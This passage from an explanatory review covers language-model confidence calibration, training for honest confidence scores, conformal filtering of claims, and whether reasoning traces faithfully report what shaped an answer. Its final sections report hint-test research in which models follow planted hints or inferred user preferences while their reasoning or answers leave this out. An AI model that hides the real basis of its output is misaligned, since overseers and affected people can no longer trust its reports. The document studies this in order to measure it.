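With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. But the average conceals a sharp split between the five reasoning models, which their makers market for working through a problem before answering, and the six ordinary chat models:

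| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups were almost equally good at guessing ages, so the difference lies in how well they judged their guesses. Reasoning may have improved calibration, but other things may have contributed. The groups contained different models, some of the chat models were small or old, and the life tables are public, so models could have memorised them. Michael and colleagues searched the written reasoning for signs of memorisation and found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong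 evidence of it in only one of 751 replies and still had an ECE of 0.040. Reasoning didn't reliably help on other tasks. On the law school puzzles, the same model stated 81% confidence and got 42% right.

### Newer models, and a task closer to office work

There is less evidence for newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions, asking for the answer and the confidence together. Sonnet had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUC of 0.94, and DeepSeek had 0.029 and 0.96. These are much better than most older results for stated confidence.

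It is hard to say how much better, because Sonnet made only eight mistakes and DeepSeek nine. Both got more than 90% right, and a model that accurate could reach a low ECE by writing "92%" every time. The high AUCs rule out a strategy that simple, but each of Sonnet's eight wrong answers accounts for an eighth of its AUC. Asking about the same answers again in equivalent words also shifted the scores by 4 to 8 points on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold.

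Meyer and colleagues also read every answer that the automatic marking had rejected and found that seven had been rejected by mistake. In one case, the dataset credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. When a confident right answer is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence, so studies that rely on automatic marking may make models look somewhat worse than they are.

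Trivia is also an easy case for a confidence score, since a model often either remembers the fact or doesn't. The results look very different when a model has to judge a text. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models grade students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Each model decided whether an answer met a given marking criterion and rated its confidence in that decision from 1 to 10. The task resembles deciding whether a file shows savings below a limit.

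The average ECE was 0.166. The AUCs, averaged within groups of smaller and larger models, ranged from 0.57 to 0.64, close to that of the supplier's invented record. Between 70% and 78% of the grades were right, but 86% of the confidence scores, including both stated scores and those from token probabilities, were above 80%, so a threshold of 80% would have excluded few grades.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also examined how useful such scores are in practice. Suppose a school automatically accepts the grades with the highest confidence scores, sends the rest to a teacher, and wants no more than 10% of the accepted grades to be wrong. Using the larger models' stated confidence, it could accept 4% of the chemistry grades, 17% of the electronics grades and 31% of the general science grades. Using the smaller models' stated confidence, it could accept less than 10% of the grades in every subject.

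Stated confidence was still the best calibrated of the three methods in the study, ahead of token probabilities and agreement among five samples. But on two of the three subjects, the larger models' token probabilities had a higher AUC than their stated confidence, despite a far worse ECE. In those cases, a school that chose its method by ECE alone would have picked the one that was slightly worse at finding wrong grades. The models in this study are not the newest, and it is unclear from these two papers how much of the gap between trivia and grading comes from the task and how much from the models.

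### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, measures how often models take that option when they should. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, it consists of 3,000 open questions, and the models have no tools for looking anything up. The subjects include law, health, business and software engineering. The company publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

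rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the remaining questions, not on all questions.

In the autumn 2026 results, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, was at the other end of the range in temperament. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers were wrong, and 12 out of the 21 questions in every 100 that it failed to get right is a rate of roughly 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

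Yet Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score of any model in the test, because it knew so much. It got about 12 wrong out of every 91 questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, or 13%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest rate, 8%. In a September snapshot of the test's previous version, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%.

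Whether a guess is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under the net score, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so a question is worth answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a false statement in a benefits file does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should answer only when that chance is above 90%. A stated probability would let each office set its own cut-off, which is already fixed if the model only answers or declines.

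The test is less informative about summaries, because it checks what a model remembers and gives it no file to read. Its hallucination rate is also easy to confuse with other rates of the same name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same day. Readers can't compare a 2% rate from one source with a 57% rate from another unless they know what each source counted and what it divided by.

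### Training a model to report its chances

Some of the overconfidence may come from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and that a model gets 0 whether it makes a confident mistake or admits it doesn't know.

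The remedy is to make the stated number count, in such a way that the honest number pays best. A squared penalty does this. Let p be the actual probability that the answer is right and q the confidence the model states. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on q, so changing the score does not affect it. The first term is a square, so its smallest possible value is zero, which it reaches only when q = p. A score above or below p therefore makes the expected penalty larger.

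The squaring matters. If the penalty were simply the distance between the score and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to claim certainty:

| Stated confidence, when the true chance is 70% | Expected squared penalty | Expected penalty by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The squared penalty also has a loophole, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and marking it 0%. Damani and colleagues close it by keeping the ordinary reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracting the squared penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right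 and stating that probability accurately. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, marked 30%, earns 0.09 on average, while a certain mistake marked 0% earns 0.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model again scores best on average by reporting the true probability, but this reward penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer marked 99% gets twice the penalty of one marked 90%. Adding a reward of 1 for being right would reopen the loophole that favors deliberate mistakes, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate mistake marked 0% would earn 0. The paper avoids this by having the model write its answer first and training only the confidence that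 follows, so the model gains nothing by changing its answer.

Both methods worked very well on the kind of question used in training and less well on others. The table compares Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method with the untrained model, and Damani and colleagues' method with ordinary right-or-wrong training.

| Training | Tested on | ECE without → with | AUC without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, on trivia | New trivia questions | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
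| | Medical exam questions | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | Common-sense questions | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Damani and colleagues, on questions about several paragraphs | New questions of that kind | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| | Six other tests, averaged | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

The accuracy of the answers stayed about the same in both studies. In the common-sense test, the AUC improved but the ECE did not, so the scores had become more useful for picking out mistakes but were still just as far from the actual share of correct answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that ECE alone can fail to measure what a reader needs, as the supplier's trick with 70% also showed.

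Damani and colleagues' method also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, so they tested whether the reward or the analysis was responsible for the improvement. Asking the ordinarily trained model for that analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even without the analysis. The reward evidently improved calibration much more than the analysis did.

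Each of their training questions came with eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of the cases one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when the evidence was incomplete. That would help with a benefits file that lacked a bank statement, but it is less clear that it would help the woman with the £17,200, whose sister's letter was in the file.

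Both studies used small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) and short questions with known answers. An office would need many checked summaries to train a model on its own work. Without them, it would have to rely on the results for unfamiliar tasks, where Damani and colleagues' trained model still had an average ECE of 0.21 and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. If the model were overconfident by that much on benefits files, the statements it marked 92% would be right about 71% of the time.

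## Can confidence be reported for a whole letter or report?

Most calibration tests score one short answer at a time, but the refusal letter contains perhaps twenty claims, including the date of the woman's application, her rent, her balance, the savings limit, the decision and the deadline for requesting a review. A single "92%" on such a letter could mean that 92% of its claims are right, or that the whole letter has a 92% chance of being right, which is a much stronger claim.

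### The arithmetic of twenty claims

Suppose each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So nearly two in three letters contain a mistake, although a reader who checked only one claim would almost always find it correct. For a whole letter to be right 92% of the time, each claim would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

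Claims in a real letter are rarely independent. If the model misreads the bank statement, it may get the balance, the comparison with the limit and the refusal all wrong. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, each claim is right 95% of the time and letters contain one mistake on average.

| How the mistakes fall | Letters with no mistake |
|---|---|
| One letter in 20 is wrong throughout, and the rest are perfect | 95% |
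| Claims stand or fall in four independent groups of five | 81% |
| All 20 claims are independent | 36% |
| Every letter has exactly one mistake | 0% |

The claim scores alone therefore show only that the chance of a letter having no errors is between 0% and 95%. Someone has to check whole letters to find out where in that range it falls.

Counting mistakes also gives them all the same weight. Suppose a letter contains ten minor claims, such as that the payslips arrived, and one deadline for requesting a review. If only the deadline is wrong, 91% of the claims are right, but the applicant may lose her chance of a review. An office could allow for this by estimating the expected harm, Σ (1 − pᵢ) × hᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that claim i is right and hᵢ is the harm done if it is wrong. Say a wrong minor claim does 1 unit of harm and a wrong deadline does 100. Ten minor claims at 80% contribute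 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2, while the deadline, at 95%, contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5. A caseworker who has time to check only one claim should check the deadline, even though it has the highest score. The confidence scores do not include hᵢ, so someone who knows what the letter is for has to estimate it.

### Splitting the text

The usual remedy is to score individual claims instead of the whole text. A language model splits the text into short statements that a person could check separately, and a program scores each one. The office can then delete the low-scoring claims, soften them, or flag them for a caseworker before the letter goes out.

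Splitting a text into claims is difficult. "Her savings of £17,200 put her above the limit" contains at least three claims: the account held £17,200, all of the money is hers, and the limit is £16,000. The second is false but only implied, so a program that overlooks it leaves the mistake without a score. Omissions don't get a score either. The summary doesn't mention the sister's letter on page 31, so there is no claim about it to score.

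The scores must also separate true claims from false ones. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim. Of the 100 claims, 88 could be checked against Wikipedia. The 83 true claims had an average confidence of 92%, and the five false ones averaged 83%, with one scoring at least 90%. The scores ranked true claims above false ones fairly well (AUC 0.88), but few readers would take 83% as a warning. Five false claims are too few for a firm estimate. The automated checking was also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 5 initially marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand.

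### A guarantee for what remains

Deleting every claim scored below 80% does not guarantee any level of accuracy if the scores are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a cut-off that does, whatever the quality of the scores. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to bound the error rate on new ones.

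Suppose the benefits office checks every claim in 19 past summaries. For each summary, it finds the safe cut-off, which is the lowest score at which deleting every claim below it leaves only true claims. If the highest-scoring false claim in a summary has a score of 0.70, the safe cut-off is just above 0.70. The office sorts the 19 safe cut-offs and chooses the 18th lowest. A new summary's safe cut-off is unknown, but if the summary comes from the same mix of cases, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places among the other 19. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the one the office chose. So if the office deletes every claim in the new summary that scores below its chosen cut-off, there is at least a 90% chance that all the remaining claims are true.

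In general, with n checked texts and a tolerated error rate of α, the office takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest cut-off (the brackets mean rounding up), and

P(every remaining claim is right) ≥ 1 − α

A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 checked texts. The guarantee covers the whole text. Because each cut-off also comes from a whole text, the guarantee holds however the mistakes within a text depend on one another, which makes this method better than multiplying claim scores together.

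The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence of old ones. "Right" means supported by whatever reference the checkers used, so if they compare a summary only with the March statement, the guarantee covers only agreement with that statement. The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible sets of checked texts. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method by repeatedly setting the cut-off on 25 texts and applying it to 25 others. The share of fully correct outputs matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. An office has only one set of checked texts, so it can't tell whether the resulting cut-off will do better or worse than the target.

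How much text has to be deleted depends on the task. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the texts, and each claim's score was how often it reappeared in five further answers. Only about a quarter of the biographies were initially free of false claims, and raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of all the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to about 93%. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised it by a similar amount, from 75%.

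In one case, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and his award nominations but kept the outline of his career. That loss is tolerable in a biography, but a refusal letter without its dates and amounts would be much less useful to the applicant.

### What followed

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough stress test. The researchers gave the models reference material to write from, much as a benefits office gives its model a file. At high targets the filter often left nothing, or nothing useful, and the guarantee counts an empty text as a success because it contains no false claims. The guarantee's main assumption is that the checked texts used to set the cut-off resemble the texts being filtered, and it could fail when they did not. When a cut-off set on claims written by GPT-4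 was applied to text from a smaller model, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share fell sharply when the researchers replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims into the checked texts as well restored the promised rate, but left many more outputs empty. An office that changes its model or its application form would therefore need to check a new set of summaries.

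They also found that small programs trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. This is encouraging for offices that hold the source documents.

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for the few files with disputed ownership, just as a calibrated score can. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) addresses this with guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off to each prompt. Both methods still depend on someone having checked enough unusual files.

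Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. If the filter removes "all of the money is hers" and keeps "she is over the limit", the conclusion is left without its premise. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to support one another as well as be true. This requires a record of which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that such a record may not be available in practice.

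Softening keeps a claim but makes it less specific. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), a model does this until the claim reaches a chosen level of confidence. "You must ask for a review by 30 April" might become "There is a time limit for asking for a review", which is more likely to be true but doesn't give the applicant the date she needs. Flagging is better for a claim like that, because the caseworker can then look up the date.

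None of these methods can restore what the model left out. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses the same statistics to try to guarantee that a summary keeps the important content. Somebody must still decide what counts as important. A letter from a sister, for example, may seem unimportant to someone who doesn't know whose money is involved.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

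Another approach keeps the claims and states the doubt in the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a text by the forecasts a reader makes after reading it. The reader later meets a related question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these probabilities are calibrated, so that when the reader gives the most likely answer a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time. A text can meet this standard using percentages, hedges or a list of alternatives.

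Under this definition, some claims can count more than others, depending on the questions used. If a test question is about when the applicant must reply, a wrong deadline counts heavily, while the letter's courtesies don't count at all. A model calibrated on one set of questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on the questions an applicant would ask.

Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim had appeared, and Llama was trained to imitate the merged paragraphs. They then trained Llama by reinforcement learning with the reward ln f(x, z)ᵧ, the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer y. As with the logarithmic reward for single answers, the model gets the highest reward on average by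 expressing its confidence honestly, but here the reward depends on the reader's probability instead of one stated by the model.

Readers of the resulting text made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a version trained only for accuracy, and they were right at least as often. This was true of human and simulated readers on trivia, and of simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Versions based on GPT-4 had far more knowledge, but their readers' forecasts were about equally well calibrated. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which made the test cleaner but less like the applicant's situation, since the applicant knows whose savings they are.

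The trained model also hedged individual claims in biographies, a task it was not trained on. Its claims were more often true than those of the version trained for accuracy, partly because more of them were vague. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a South African designer of racing cars, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". The hedge rightly warns of doubt about his birthplace, but a reader who relied on it would still think he was born in one of those two countries, and both are wrong.

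Later work treats a hedge as a range of probabilities, not a single value. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary of hedges, each with a spread of probabilities, to adjust the wording after the model has written its text. *SelfReflect* questions hedging a single answer at all, and proposes that a model summarise its possible answers and how likely each one is.

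### Do hedges match the model's own uncertainty?

A hedge can match the model's accuracy or the model's own uncertainty. If a model makes the same mistake on every run, such as overlooking page 31, wording that matched its own uncertainty would be firm, even though its accuracy on such files would justify doubtful wording.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured the match with the model's own uncertainty, which they call faithful calibration. (It concerns hedges, and is separate from whether a rationale is faithful.) They tested 16 models on ten datasets. A judge model split each response into claims and rated how decisively each was worded, from 0 to 1. The tested model then answered 20 more times, and its confidence in a claim was the share of those answers that agreed with it, an idea close to semantic entropy. For a response with N claims, decisiveness dᵢ and confidence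 cᵢ, the score is

F = 1 − Σ |dᵢ − cᵢ| / N

Suppose a summary states two claims without hedging. If one recurs in every run and the other in 70% of runs, the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and F is 0.85. Liu and colleagues then averaged F across levels of confidence, giving each level equal weight, so that a model could not score well just by stating everything with certainty.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many wrote almost no hedges, even when their answers changed from run to run. With the best of several simple instructions, chosen separately for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models now typically score 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 is the score for wording unrelated to confidence.

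That reading of the scale is too generous, because scores up to 0.75 don't prove that hedges follow confidence. A model that asserts everything does score 0.5, since its confidence averages 0.5 across evenly spread levels. But a model that worded every claim as a coin toss would have an average gap of only 0.25 and so would score 0.75, even though its hedges would carry no information. In a separate check, Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and found a statistically significant link for only two of the 16 models.

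MetaFaith prompts describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On one set of trivia questions, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Human judges preferred the new responses to those from a simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. Prompts with the hedging examples but without the description of self-awareness achieved between half and three quarters of the gain in the four models tested, so some of the improvement may simply come from hedging more.

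Liu and colleagues also tested three methods designed to match confidence to factual accuracy, using four models and four datasets. The simple instruction alone had scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Adding a method that gives more weight to the relevant words when computing confidence lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.17. A prompt that has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence lowered them to between 0.17 and 0.29. The third method, temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities with one number fitted to past answers, raised the score in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in five. Methods that aim at accuracy can therefore make hedging a much worse guide to the model's own uncertainty, but they did not always do so.

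A hedge might still be useful if a model used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) proposes measuring a model's average internal confidence when it writes a hedge such as "I think", and checking whether that average stays the same from task to task. If it does, an office could learn that its model's "I think" means 90% confidence, but the applicant would have no way of knowing this.

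### Thirty models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated certainty with internal signals. Instead of studying hedges, it had 30 open models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The study compared these ratings with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer on eight classification tasks, and with semantic entropy on two tasks with free answers.

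Across the classification settings, the correlation between the two signals on individual items averaged only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each signal within each combination of task, model and prompt, and the correlation between these averages was 0.48. A supplier could truthfully report the higher figure, but the lower one is closer to the situation of the caseworker, who is reading a single file.

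Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the ratings less accurate as probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in untuned ones. Terranova and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, where tuning consistently improved the calibration of both hedges and stated numbers. The studies used different tasks, and the effect of tuning is best treated as unsettled. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement among samples, hedges, and then stated numbers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ranked stated numbers first when models graded students' answers, so this ranking also seems to vary with the task.

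In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks to the prompt also raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Asking the models to report those probabilities made no significant difference.

The ratings were of some use. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and took a vote. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by the 0-to-10 rating raised it to 78.3%.

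## Do a model's stated reasons describe what shaped its text?

The caseworker's summary gave a reason, "the March bank statement shows £17,200", as well as a score. The engineer in the earlier example tested that reason by removing the statement and running the model again. Researchers have run similar experiments on dozens of models, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments, the stated reasons usually leave out whatever changed the answer, while in others they are a fairly good guide to how the model behaves.

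### Reasoning, summaries and reasons given afterwards

Many models now write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read this text, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of it for their newest models, which can leave out parts of the reasoning. A model can also give a reason after it has answered, because someone asks why or because the prompt tells it to add one. The "Reason" line on the caseworker's screen came after the finding, so it can't have influenced the finding.

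Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but doesn't always. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post hoc if the conclusion was already settled before the model wrote the reasoning. The paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the last eighteen probably had little effect on it.

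Reasoning text can influence a model's answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard while their memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The notes keep the work going, but they leave out most of the thinking, and the person may use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The paper also describes a program that computes the sixth Catalan number by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs each number to compute the next, but the list doesn't contain the rule. The paper concludes that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, which is too sweeping, because how much the text reveals varies a great deal between models and situations.

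### The hint test

To check whether a reason is faithful, a researcher has to know what really caused the answer. The hint test gets around this by supplying the cause. It goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023), and has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D.
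3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The test measures the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches from B to D and argues for D on its merits without mentioning the professor, the case counts as unfaithful. The "previously refused" stamp in the benefits file would act as a hint in the same way.

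In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's in 39%. When the prompt said that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and DeepSeek's in 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

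Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also reveal more in it. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

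Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice questions with planted hints are unlike office work. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without much reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write out more of what its answer is actually based on.

### Newer figures, and what counts as a mention

Both of those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a model switched its answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

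The kind of hint mattered more. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 79.4% of cases when the hint offered an answer obtained without authorization, 53.9% when it cited a professor, and 35.5% when it said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The stamp in the benefits file is most like the last hint because it also reports an earlier decision on the same question.

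Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies, but part of the difference probably comes from the studies' different rules for what to count. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. In the first, a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search but passed the cases it missed to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

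| Share counted as faithful | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Hints citing a professor | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

Suppose a model's reasoning reads: "The professor favours D. Looking at the chemistry, D also fits, because the compound is acidic." This mentions the professor but gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer. A phrase search counts it as faithful, but a judge that checks whether the answer depends on the professor's hint may not. With hints that cited a professor, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

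Young doesn't call any of the methods the right one. A bare mention might be enough for the caseworker. If he saw any mention of an earlier refusal in the reasoning, he would know to look at the file again, whether or not the model gave the stamp as its reason. A passing mention is much weaker evidence for an auditor who wants to know what caused the finding.

### What the reader doesn't get to see

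These rates all concern the reasoning, but most readers see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where models had followed a wrong hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The share with hint words only in the reasoning was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In 819 cases from GPT-OSS-120B, no answer contained a hint word.

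The method is crude. Its word lists include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in other contexts when the reasoning runs to thousands of words. A short answer to a multiple-choice question also leaves less room for explanation. The true gap may well be smaller than 55.4%, but a gap in this direction is bad for an external reader. The applicant gets a letter that the model drafted from a summary, and both the summary and the letter can omit all of the reasoning behind the letter.

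These tests usually put the hint in the question itself, whereas a model doing office work finds most of its material in documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in 15 open-weight models. Each model responded to scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and was given material that revealed the user's leanings. Some of the material stated the preference outright, and the rest was raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. Either kind could appear in the user's own message or as the result of a search the model appeared to have made.

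They then measured how often an answer followed the preference although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

U = F × (1 − V)

Here F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, U is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30.

In all 15 models, V was lower when the material came from a search than when the same words were in the user's message. This gap ranged from 0.08 in GLM 5.2 to 0.77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. V was also lower in every model when the preference was only implied. Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between search results and user messages in seven models, though in some of them mostly by making the reasoning about the user's message less open. Telling the models that someone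 would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

The absolute levels are less certain than the comparison. Overall, between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, and the preferences came in opposed pairs, such as liberal and conservative. Some answers may have matched by chance, and reasoning that mentioned no tailoring would then have been accurate. The comparison is still a warning for the benefits office, whose model would read the "previously refused" stamp inside a document, with nothing indicating that it should count.

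### Has the hint test worn out?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests yield fewer usable cases now, because the best models no longer fall for hints the way older ones did. They point out that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it had no workable replacement.

That judgement was too strong, because the test still mostly works. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models switch to some wrong answers when a hint points to them, though they are more likely to follow a hint that is right. Their reasoning also acknowledges wrong hints more often than right ones. A study that uses only wrong hints may therefore overstate how open a model's reasoning is in ordinary use, where much of the extra information in a prompt is correct.

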